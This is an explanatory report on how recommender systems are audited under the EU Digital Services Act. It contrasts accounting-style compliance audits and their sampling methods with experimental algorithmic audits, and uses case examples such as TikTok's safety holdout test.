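# Auditing recommender systems: the limits of financial and compliance audits, and what algorithmic audits add

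## Recommender systems and the two kinds of audit

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees, such as posts on a social network, videos in an app or goods on a marketplace. Most recommenders do this by predicting how the user will respond. Their rankings determine which few dozen items, out of millions, a person sees in one sitting, so legislators and researchers want to know how these systems behave. Investigations of this behaviour are usually called audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Accounting firms do most of these audits, using methods their profession developed for company accounts and IT systems. Researchers and journalists have created a different kind of audit, in which they use the recommender under controlled conditions,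 or collect what it showed to real users, and measure the results.

### How a feed comes about

X, formerly Twitter, has released code for its "For You" feed, which makes the steps fairly easy to follow. According to the documentation, *x algorithm*, the system first gathers candidate posts from two places: accounts that the user follows, and a search through everything else on the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates for each candidate the probability that this particular user will engage with it in various ways, such as liking, replying or sharing. A weighted sum of those probabilities gives the post its score:

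score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + …

The model estimates the probabilities, and the company sets the weights to reflect what it wants from the feed. Changing the weights can change the ranking. Suppose a video service counts two responses, finishing a video (weight 1) and sharing it (weight 4). For one user, video A has a 60% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of being shared, so it scores 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68. Video B, at 45% and 10%, scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 and ranks higher. If the company lowers the weight of a share to 1, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.55, so A ranks higher, although neither the user nor the model has changed.

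The platform logs the user's reaction to the ranked items, adds it to the user's history, and uses that history for its next predictions. In a version of the documentation reproduced by HackerNoon, X's engineers write that they removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb, and that the model determines relevance from what the user has liked, replied to and shared. So there may be no line of code that explains why a given person sees so much of a given subject.

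Marta, an invented user, opens an account with a short-video service on Monday. The service has almost no data about her, so it shows her twenty videos, five each on cooking, football, comedy and running. She finishes four of the running videos and one from each of the other subjects.

On Tuesday the system predicts that Marta is much more likely to finish a running video than a video on any other subject. It gives running eleven places and the other subjects three each. Two of the eleven running videos are about losing weight before a race. Marta watches both to the end, one of them twice. She doesn't like, comment on or search for anything.

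By Thursday, fifteen of the twenty videos are about running or dieting, nine of them about dieting, and none are about football. Marta finishes most of what she sees, so her history now looks like that of someone with a strong interest in diets. The log accurately records what she watched, but the system chose the list she watched from. It dropped football based on eight videos and now collects no further evidence about her interest in it. In this recommendation feedback loop, the ranking determines which behaviour the platform can observe, and that behaviour shapes the next ranking.

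If Marta likes running and has no trouble with food, the loop may simply give her a better feed than she had on Monday. But the same loop could quickly lead a vulnerable user to harmful videos. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that TikTok's recommendations pushed eating-disorder videos to vulnerable users within minutes after they created an account.

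### Four sources of change

Marta's own history is one of four reasons why Thursday's feed differs from Monday's. It takes effect fastest, since a single session can change the feed.

Retraining can also change a user's feed. The company periodically refits its model on the logged behaviour of all its users. If thousands of people watched diet videos to the end this week, the new model may predict that Marta will too, even if she has not opened the app since Tuesday. Her behaviour is also part of the data that shapes other users' feeds.

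Engineers also change the code and goals of the ranking. Changing the share weight, as in the example above, is one such change, but real ones can be much broader. When X released its code in January 2026, Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, PPC Land reported. The May 2026 release notes in *x algorithm* list new sources of candidates, including advertisements, topics and suggested accounts to follow, and new inputs about the user, such as IP address and mutual follows. By then, an audit of the January system would have described a version that X no longer ran.

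Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Marta may have been in one group on Wednesday and her twin sister, with an identical history and the same app, in another. They would then have seen different feeds at the same moment, and neither could have discovered why.

People upload videos every minute, so even an unchanged recommender would produce a different feed on Thursday than on Monday. Most of the difficulty in auditing a recommender is separating the causes of such differences. Someone who had only Marta's two feeds could not tell how much of the difference came from her, the retrained model, an engineer's decision, a test or the supply of videos.

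### One word, two practices

Solarova and colleagues define an audit broadly as a structured, objective and documented process of gathering and evaluating evidence to determine whether specific criteria are met. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that people now apply the word to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, find two main uses of the word: verifying that a system complies with requirements, and testing a particular aspect of its behaviour, such as bias.

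A compliance audit belongs to the first use. The auditor examines whether an organisation's policies, procedures and controls meet stated requirements. A control is any procedure or technical check that the organisation uses to make sure it meets a requirement. In a company's accounts, a typical control is the rule that two managers must approve every large payment. The auditor reads the rule, interviews the people who apply it, and checks a sample of payments for both signatures. Firms that audit platforms under the DSA work in much the same way, under international assurance standards and detailed EU rules.

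An algorithmic audit tests what a system does by giving it controlled or recorded user behaviour and measuring its outputs. The method developed from research on discrimination and has little to do with accounting. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, describes the earlier audits as field experiments in which researchers randomly vary one or more characteristics of real or fictitious people, send them out as applicants, and observe the effect on an outcome such as a job interview. These experiments were useful because employers and landlords who discriminate seldom admit it in a survey.

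Historians of the method disagree about where it started. Vecchione and colleagues trace its activist roots to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers jointly surveyed race relations in their communities. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. But the controlled experiment itself seems to have begun in Britain in the 1960s. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace it to a 1967 study by the research institute Political and Economic Planning, which W. W. Daniel published in 1968. In that study, professional actors matched in everything relevant except ethnic origin applied for the same jobs and housing.

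Almost at once, in 1969, the sociologist Robin Ward objected to this design because minority testers might unintentionally behave in ways that would prove discrimination. In the same year Jowell and Prescott-Clarke sent employers pairs of written applications instead. This removed the influence of testers' behavior, and the researchers could control every word and publish the texts for others to check. However, a letter can test only whether an employer invites the applicant to interview.

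Online platforms came into view in the 2010s. Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study, which Penn HCI's *AI Auditing* places among the early audits of this kind, found Google advertisements 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed carrying the audit study over to platforms in general, and sketched five designs. Researchers could:

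- read the platform's code;
- ask users to share what they see;
- send the platform automated queries;
- run "sock puppets", programs that pose as users;
- pay or recruit people to act as testers.

They had doubts about reading the code, because an algorithm's behavior depends on the data it processes. They also had doubts about sock puppets, which they thought would probably break American computer-access law. They thought paid testers were the most promising option. But in 2021 Vecchione and colleagues wrote that experimental audits often rely on sock puppets, which they compare to the fictitious applicants in correspondence studies.

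Online audits differ from the earlier housing and hiring studies in two ways. First, the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithmic audit usually targets one company, which may well resist, as Sandvig and colleagues expected. Second, an auditor of a recommender has to test a sequence of decisions, because each depends on the ones before. A hiring experiment tests one decision at one moment, and one fictitious application doesn't usually affect how an employer treats the next. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such experiments, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer.

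Researchers define the terms for auditor independence inconsistently, as they do the word "audit". Hartmann and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company, and class the big accounting firms as second-party. Solarova and colleagues call an audit second-party when a customer or business partner conducts it, and third-party when an independent certification body or a public authority does. Asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and what access the auditor had is safer than relying on these labels.

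### What the Digital Services Act requires

Six articles of the DSA matter most for recommender systems. Some apply to online platforms generally, with exemptions for small firms. Others apply only to "very large online platforms" and search engines, those that reach about 10% of the EU population each month, which the European Commission puts at 45 million users in *The Digital Services Act*.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
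|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language, along with any options for changing them; where several orderings are available, let users choose between them |
| 28 | Online platforms that minors can use | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security; show them no advertising based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large services | Identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the service, including its algorithms |
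| 35 | Very large services | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Very large services | Pay for an independent audit of compliance at least once a year |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Marta's Thursday feed would not satisfy Article 38, though a feed in order of posting time normally would.

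Article 27 has a forerunner from well before the web. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and ranked its own flights first. In 1984, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required the operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they currently used to rank flights and how much weight each carried. A person could write down those criteria, but the "main parameters" are harder to state when a neural network has learned its own criteria.

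Articles 34 and 35, which cover systemic risks, are the broadest. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The company assesses them itself, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) treats this assessment as partly a form of internal algorithmic audit, for which the law prescribes no particular method. The outside auditor under Article 37 must therefore judge, among other things, how well the company has assessed its own risks.

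Article 38 illustrates the difference between the two practices. A compliance auditor might read the specification of the non-profiled feed, interview the engineers, inspect the settings and try the switch that turns profiling off. An algorithmic auditor might create two accounts with very different histories, turn profiling off on both, and check whether their feeds still differ in ways that match those histories. The test accounts could expose a leak of personal data into the ranking that the engineers don't know about, but they would never detect an internal approval process, which the interviews could reveal.

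The European Commission enforces these rules against the very large services, and national authorities supervise the rest. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu among the companies with designated services; in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, and the platforms Roblox and Reddit. A case usually begins with requests for information and may proceed to a formal investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision. The company can end it early by agreeing to binding commitments. A final decision can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices.

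By late 2026 the Commission was using these powers regularly. In July it fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA penalty to that date according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). In October it accepted an action plan from Temu, which had already received a €200 million fine, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported. Under the plan, Temu must examine whether its recommendations increase the spread of illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

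TikTok also faces a preliminary finding of breach, which the European Commission (2026) listed among its November news. On 3 December, the Commission issued one against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it alleges that Meta neither assessed the risk properly nor took effective measures against it, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk assessments. Over much of the same period, Meta was paying for the yearly audits that Article 37 requires.

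## How a compliance audit gathers evidence and forms an opinion

The first audits under the DSA followed *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), according to Solarova and colleagues, who drew on the audit reports. The standard comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), includes updates to July 2022. The standard covers opinions on anything other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report, compliance with a law, or whether a service gives value for money. Because these subjects vary so much, it mostly describes a process, and an auditor follows much the same steps for a recommender system as for a payments department.

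Suppose a wholesaler requires two managers to approve every payment above €10,000. It made 4,000 such payments last year and has hired an auditor to give an opinion on whether its staff followed the rule.

### Scope, criteria and assurance

The auditor and the wholesaler first agree in writing on the scope, in this case all payments above €10,000 from January to December. Usually the client makes a claim, such as "we complied with our payment rule last year", and the auditor checks it. Any gap between the claim and what a correct evaluation would show is a misstatement, whether someone lied, made a mistake or left something out.

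The auditor then needs audit criteria, the benchmarks for judging compliance. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Two managers approved the payment before the bank released the money" is a reliable criterion, but "Staff handle payments with due care" is not, because the standard rules out "vague descriptions of expectations". The choice of criteria can also determine the result. One auditor might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved, another by repeat purchases over three months, and the same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

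The auditor also decides how large a problem must be to matter to readers of the opinion, which accountants call materiality. In company accounts, this threshold is often an amount of money, but the nature of a failure can also count. For example, one unapproved payment to a director's brother may matter more than twenty signatures that came a day late.

Finally, the two sides agree on the level of assurance, or how much confidence the opinion should give its readers. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts more risk and does less work, perhaps asking staff questions and comparing quarterly totals without testing the controls. The IAASB does not attach a percentage to either level and considers that they can't ordinarily be quantified.

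### Weighing the risks

Before choosing checks, the auditor considers three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that improper payments would occur without controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to stop or correct them in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks would miss them too.

An undetected problem has to get through all three stages, so its probability is a product. Say that the wholesaler has an inherent risk of 40%, a control risk of 25% and a detection risk of 50%:

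0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

If the auditor learns that the managers approve everything without looking, control risk rises to 100%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor must then reduce detection risk to 12.5% by checking many more payments. Good controls let the auditor check fewer payments, which is why compliance auditors spend so much of their time on controls. These numbers are only illustrative; in practice auditors weigh the risks by professional judgement, and the IAASB doubts that anyone could measure them precisely.

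### Testing a control's design and operation

An auditor testing a control has to answer two questions, which *AS 2201* covers in more detail than ISAE 3000 does. AS 2201 is a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. It applies to controls over financial reporting, not to DSA audits, but the reasoning is the same.

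The auditor first tests the control's *design*, meaning whether it would prevent or catch the errors that matter if competent people with the right authority followed it exactly. A common test is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one payment from the invoice to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions people along the way. At the wholesaler, a walkthrough might reveal that a clerk can split an €18,000 invoice into two payments of €9,000, neither of which needs a second approval. That would be a design flaw, because the control would fail even if everyone obeyed it.

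If the design is sound, the auditor tests the *operation*: whether people applied the control as designed. Solarova and colleagues list five techniques that auditors took over from financial auditing. For the payment rule they would look like this:

- **Inspection.** The auditor pulls payment records and looks for two approvals, both dated before the bank released the money.
- **Observation.** The auditor sits with the managers while they approve a batch of payments.
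- **Inquiry.** The auditor asks the managers what they check, and who approves payments when one of them is on holiday.
- **Confirmation.** The auditor asks the bank which payments it made and who authorised them.
- **Re-performance.** The auditor takes the order, invoice and delivery note for a past payment, repeats the manager's check, and compares the result with the manager's decision.

The IAASB also lists recalculation, such as adding up the payments again, and analytical procedures, in which the auditor works out what the figures should look like and investigates any differences. For example, if payments between €9,000 and €10,000 tripled in the month after the rule came in, staff are probably splitting invoices.

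The PCAOB ranks four of these techniques from weakest to strongest evidence: inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. It does not accept inquiry alone as proof that a control works. Observation is limited because managers may take more care while an auditor is watching. The IAASB adds that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when it is direct rather than inferred, and when it was documented at the time rather than recalled later, though it warns of important exceptions. Management must also sign a statement that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor needs this statement but can't base the opinion on it.

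### How many payments to check

The auditor can't inspect all 4,000 payments, so a sample has to do. Let p be the share of payments that lack a second approval. If the auditor draws n payments independently and at random, the chance that every one of them is in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean sample would be so surprising that the auditor can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

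(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, 58 payments are just too few, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. With 59 the chance falls to 0.048.

| Failure rate to rule out | Payments needed, with no failure among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The required sample is roughly 3 divided by p, so halving the failure rate that the auditor wants to rule out doubles the sample. A clean sample of 59 is still compatible with a failure rate just under 5%, which at the wholesaler would mean almost 200 payments without a second approval. If one of the 59 payments lacks a second approval, the auditor can only rule out failure rates above about 8%. To allow for one failure and still rule out 5%, the auditor would have had to plan for a sample of 93 payments.

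The formula works only if the files are drawn at random, not picked by the finance department, and the auditor can recognise a failure. The sample also has to cover the whole period, because 59 payments from March don't show whether the control worked in August, when one of the managers was away. The PCAOB advises auditors to balance testing over a longer period against testing close to the date that the opinion refers to, because both strengthen the evidence. Neither standard prescribes 95% confidence or a minimum sample, and a control doesn't have to work every time for an auditor to call it effective.

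### Why one test can be enough for software

Suppose the wholesaler now buys payment software that blocks any payment over €10,000 until two managers approve it. The auditor enters two payments above that limit, one with a single approval and one with two. If the software blocks the first and releases the second, repeating the test 58 times would add very little evidence, because the software runs the same instructions on the same kind of input.

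The PCAOB builds on this with a strategy called benchmarking. Fully automated controls are not prone to human lapses, so an auditor who has tested one in an earlier year may use that test as a baseline and rely on its result without repeating it. The auditor must first verify that the control has not changed since. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing those. A report of the dates on which the company's programs were last compiled can serve as evidence that nobody has altered the code. The strategy works especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify it.

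A control can fail even if its code stays the same. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest and depends on the accuracy of a rate table. At the wholesaler, someone could weaken the control without touching the program by adding an assistant to the list of managers. New kinds of input can also break a control. One that assumes all amounts are positive stops working once credits appear as negative amounts. The auditor therefore has to establish a new baseline periodically, at an interval that depends on the circumstances, and should be more reluctant to use benchmarking if the application changes often.

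Ledgers and payment systems fit these methods well. Every payment leaves a record, so the auditor can list them all and draw a fair sample. The record usually shows whether staff followed the rule, and the bank keeps a second record that the company can't edit. Inspecting a payment doesn't alter it or affect the next one. Above all, as Solarova and colleagues point out, a control of this kind that works today will also work tomorrow unless someone deliberately changes it. An auditor can't assume this of a recommender that learns from its users.

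### From evidence to opinion

The level of assurance determines the wording of the opinion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the company "has complied, in all material respects", with the rule. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. This is a much weaker statement, because an auditor who examines less evidence is less likely to find a violation.

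For DSA audits, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance on every obligation within the audit's scope. It also sets out its own audit conclusions, which only partly match those of ISAE 3000.

| Conclusion under ISAE 3000 | When the auditor gives it | Closest match in a DSA audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material problem | "Positive" or "positive with comments" |
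| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a gap in the evidence, but a confined one | None |
| Adverse | The problem is both material and pervasive | "Negative" |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | An explanation of why the auditor could not reach a conclusion |

If one small branch of the wholesaler ignored the rule for a month, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, saying that the company complied "except for" that branch. If managers throughout the company shared their passwords, the opinion would be adverse. If a fire had destroyed most of the year's records, the auditor would have to withdraw or disclaim an opinion, which means declining to say whether the company complied. The IAASB expressly forbids auditors from switching to limited assurance on the grounds that they lack the evidence for reasonable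 assurance.

In a DSA audit, the auditor gives a conclusion on each obligation and then an overall opinion. Under Article 8(6), the overall opinion is negative if there is a negative conclusion "for at least one audited obligation or commitment". ISAE 3000 gives the auditor more discretion. In one of its examples, a company has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken a tenth, and the auditor has to judge whether it complied with the law as a whole. A DSA auditor has no such choice, so a platform with a single minor breach gets the same negative opinion as one with a dozen serious breaches. Readers need to look at the separate conclusions to see how much is wrong.

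All these opinions concern the past. An opinion on a process ordinarily covers only the period the auditors examined, and they draw no conclusion about whether the process will keep working.

### What the EU rules add for algorithmic systems

The European Commission adopted the Delegated Regulation in October 2023, with recommender systems explicitly in mind. Under Article 5, a platform must give its auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and explanations of the relevant algorithms and how they interact. It must also give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test environments. Article 2 extends the meaning of "misstatement" to errors in the test environment. A platform that provided a test copy that behaved differently from the live recommender would therefore be misinforming its auditor, even if every document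 was accurate.

Under Article 10(2), the auditor has to define the audit criteria "on the basis of" information that the platform supplies under Article 5, including the platform's own benchmarks. Relying on the audited company's benchmarks is hard to reconcile with the ISAE 3000 requirement that criteria be neutral. Suppose a platform has to explain its recommender in plain language and sets itself the benchmark that an explanation must be online and under 500 words. An auditor who finds this benchmark too weak would say so in a "positive with comments" opinion, which the Commission reserves for companies that have complied. The auditor could presumably reject a benchmark that defeated the purpose of the law, because the opinion must be about compliance with the DSA, but the Commission does not specify how bad a benchmark has to be before the auditor can reject it.

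Article 10(5) sets out the minimum work, using two terms from Article 2. A *test* consists of "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems". A *substantive analytical procedure* is a method for assessing information "to infer audit risks or compliance". The second definition is much looser than the accountants' idea of comparing figures with a precise expectation, and it seems to cover reading design documents and system logs. The auditor must:

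- apply both tests and analytical procedures to the company's internal controls, for every obligation;
- apply analytical procedures to compliance with every obligation, "including as regards algorithmic systems";
- test compliance directly, including by testing algorithms, where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or otherwise "deems necessary to perform tests".

Suppose a platform offers a feed without profiling, as Article 38 of the DSA requires. Its internal control might be a release checklist on which an engineer confirms that the feed uses no personal data. The auditor has to test whether engineers really complete the checklist and analyse some information about the feed, perhaps its specification and a set of logs. If the logs show requests that contain a user's viewing history, the auditor has reason for doubt and must test the feed itself. If nothing looks wrong, the auditor may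 decide that this test is unnecessary.

The preamble to the regulation supports more testing. According to recital 30, methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests", and its examples include simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing on the live service. Recital 25 gives personalisation and "recurrent updates" as reasons to design suitable tests. But recital 27 provides for tests only "in certain cases". Recitals in EU law help to interpret the articles but can't create duties of their own, so an auditor who never tested the recommender could probably defend that choice under Article 10.

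Much therefore depends on when a doubt counts as reasonable. Article 10(4) lists three triggers. The first is an external sign of risk, such as a report from the European Board for Digital Services, the body of national regulators, or guidance from the Commission. The second is an event during the audit, such as a crisis that requires the platform to act. The third is professional judgement that "leads the auditing organisation to formulate reasonable doubts", which is close to circular. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention academic studies or journalism. If researchers published evidence that a platform's non-profiled feed still used personal data, the auditor would have good reason to run a test, but no clause would automatically require one.

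Article 12 requires the auditor to choose a sample without interference from the platform and to make it representative of the whole audit period. Where appropriate, the auditor must also take account of changes to the service, personalisation, and groups such as minors. The auditor must justify the sample size and method in the audit report, but there is no minimum size. Recital 33 suggests sampling from each of the groups that personalisation may create, or stating and defending a margin of error.

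Under the zero-failure formula, the required sample grows with each group that needs its own conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to cover three languages, with minors and adults separately, which makes six groups. A sample of 59 items gives about ten per group, and ten clean items rule out only failure rates above 26%. To rule out failure rates above 5% in every group, the auditor needs 59 items in each, or 354 in total. If the platform redesigned its recommender halfway through the year, reaching the same precision before and after the change takes 708. These figures rest on the doubtful assumption that the auditor can treat items from a personalised feed as independent draws, like payments from a ledger.

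Article 11 contains the only two requirements for the quality of evidence: it must be relevant and sufficient to support the conclusions, and it must be reliable "according to the auditing organisation's professional judgment and scepticism". Solarova and colleagues argue that this open wording leads auditors to interpret the same obligation very differently, but concede that stricter standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ from one another and keep changing their algorithms. To partly offset this freedom, the regulation requires auditors to describe their criteria, their materiality thresholds, the tests they planned and any later changes of method, and to annex their test results to the report. Readers can then at least see whether an auditor tested the recommender itself or only reviewed related paperwork.

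### Auditing risk assessments and mitigation

The Delegated Regulation has a separate article on auditing each of a platform's two duties on systemic risks. Under Article 13, which covers risk assessment, the auditor examines whether the platform has "diligently identified, analysed, and assessed" its risks, how it weighed their probability and severity, which sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected.

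If a video platform launched an autoplaying feed for teenagers in September, the auditor would ask whether staff had recognised beforehand that it was likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If so, they should have completed a risk assessment before the launch, and the platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The auditor also reviews what the compliance officers did and how far top management was involved. Most of this evidence comes from reports, minutes and interviews. Again, the auditor must test the recommender itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

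Auditors can't judge from documents alone whether a platform identified its risks appropriately. They also need their own understanding of those risks. The European Commission therefore expects auditors to have expertise in systemic risks and in how recommender systems work, and lets them bring in subcontractors who have it. The platform must verify this expertise before it hires an auditor.

Article 14 requires the auditor to analyse whether mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by "assessing comparatively how the risks were addressed before and after" the platform introduced a measure. Suppose the video platform limits diet videos in teenagers' feeds from 1 May. One auditor might compare the platform's written procedures in April and June. Another might measure what teenagers saw and find that the share of diet videos fell from 8% to 5%. The phrase "how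 the risks were addressed" seems to allow either approach, although only the second produces evidence about what happened in the feeds. Something else, such as retraining the recommender, may also have caused the fall. The Commission does not prescribe a measure of exposure, a comparison group or a minimum improvement, so the auditor has to decide what counts as effective.

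## Why that evidence does not carry over to a system that learns

The wholesaler's payment software needs two facts to decide whether to release a payment: the amount and the number of approvals. The ledger records both, and the program stays the same until someone rewrites it. A recommender's output depends on more, namely the four things that changed Marta's feed during the week:

feed = f(M, H, G, C)

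M is the version of the model, including its code, its goals and the numerical weights it learned in training. H is the user's history and details such as age, country and settings. G is the set of experimental groups the company has placed the user in, and C is the content available at that moment. Many recommenders also add randomness, which the formula leaves out.

These inputs combine into far more cases than an auditor could try. Suppose a platform retrains its model every week and runs 20 independent A/B tests, each with two versions. That makes 52 × 2²⁰, or about 55 million, combinations of model and group in a year, not counting users' histories. Most of them probably make no difference to any particular legal duty, but an auditor can't tell in advance which ones do. H also changes during the audit, because the account's first session becomes part of its history for the second.

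### What each technique holds fixed

| Technique | Model version (M) | User history (H) | Experimental group (G) | Content (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and specifications | One version, often without its learned weights | Open | Open, unless the auditor also gets the experiment settings | Open |
| Observing a demonstration | The version live that day | One account, perhaps an employee's | Whichever group that account is in | That day's supply |
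| Asking staff | The system as they understand it | Typical users | Only the tests they know about | Open |
| Re-performance, such as switching a setting and comparing feeds | Fixed, if both halves run close together | One account, whose history grows during the test | Fixed but usually unknown | Nearly fixed |
| Analysing company logs | Every version in the period | As many users as the auditor samples | Known, if the logs record it | What users actually saw |

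Confirmation is missing from the table because no outside party keeps its own record of everything a feed shows, as the bank does for every transaction. Only the users saw what the platform showed them.

Holding inputs fixed is good practice in any experiment, but problems can arise when the auditor applies the result to values of M, H, G and C that nobody tried. Doing so is fairly safe with ordinary software because of what the Journal of Accountancy called in 2001 the "inherent consistency of IT processing".

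A recommender is poorly suited to benchmarking, the PCAOB's strategy of relying on an earlier test. Its behaviour depends on learned weights as much as on its code, and the company may change the system every few weeks. Retraining can change the weights without anyone recompiling the code, so a report of compilation dates might show no change.

### One account does not stand for the others

The main example is TikTok, which changed its recommender in 2021 to stop feeds from filling up with one kind of video. According to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026), the change was meant to limit runs of videos that are harmless on their own but riskier when they accumulate. TikTok withheld it from a holdout group of about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, so that it could measure the effect on everyone else.

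Most of what outsiders know about this test comes from a 14-page internal document that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023. The document is under court seal, but Bloomberg reported on it in August 2026, and *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that report. The test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning less able to keep people on the app. The staff had reviewed the account of a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022 and was in the holdout group. They wrote that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) also quotes this sentence. It establishes that he had the feed without these protections, but not that the safer feed would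 have saved him.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, draws a broader conclusion in her lawsuit against TikTok, alleging that the company gave the users in such tests an experience it had "made less safe by design", as reported in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. It also said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world. The case was still pending in October 2026.

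TikTok has a point about testing in general, because a company that gave a new safety feature to everyone at once would struggle to prove that it had any effect. The objections are to this test's length, its inclusion of minors, and its use of engagement to measure success. In August 2026 two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, sent TikTok 13 questions, which included a request for a list of every US experiment that had "withheld, disabled, delayed, or reduced a safety feature", with the number of users and minors in each, according to The Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test* (2026).

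This experiment took place in the United States and began about two years before the first DSA audit period, so no DSA auditor overlooked it. But an auditor could easily miss one like it, because a single test account has a 90% chance of landing outside a 10% holdout group. The auditor would then see the safety feature working and draw a conclusion that would be wrong for 15 million people.

More accounts help, provided the company assigns them to groups at random. As with a sample of payments, the chance that all n accounts miss the holdout group is 0.9ⁿ. With 29 accounts it is 4.7%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the group.

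Yet the auditor might inspect the app on all 29 accounts and find no difference. The feature worked inside the ranking, so every account could have the same buttons, menus and explanations. To notice a difference, the auditor would have to give every account the same interest in, say, diet videos and compare how many each one received. Even then, one unusual feed out of 29 might be a fluke. The auditor needs 89 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least five in the holdout group.

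If the company enrols only accounts that existed before the test began, an auditor cannot find the group by creating new accounts. An auditor with access to company records could instead ask the platform the senators' question and check the answer against the system that assigns users to groups. TikTok's staff were evidently able to look up one boy's group more than a year after his death.

Feeds also differ between accounts when no experiment is running. One study cited in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok personalised only around 30–50% of videos to the user's interests and interactions. A test account may therefore see many videos that other users might also see, and an auditor who skims its feed could assume it is typical. A vulnerable user's feed would differ most in the personalised part.

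Accountants face a milder version of this problem when they audit companies with many branches. The PCAOB tells them to concentrate on the branches with the most risk, and in low-risk ones they may start with controls that cover the whole company. This works if they can rank the branches by risk beforehand. With a recommender, some of the riskiest cases develop only as people use it, as with Marta, who looked like any other new user on Monday.

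### A test today does not cover next week's model

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to repeat earlier audits of the platform and found that their results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. If X releases new code every four weeks, as it plans to, the period covered by one annual audit would include about 13 versions. The output can also change without a new version. If creators upload many diet videos in January, a model that passed a test in November has different material to rank.

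For this reason, critics often call compliance audits only "point-in-time". Solarova and colleagues argue that financial auditing techniques check a control only at the moment of examination, and that nobody can overcome this limit without changing the basic approach.

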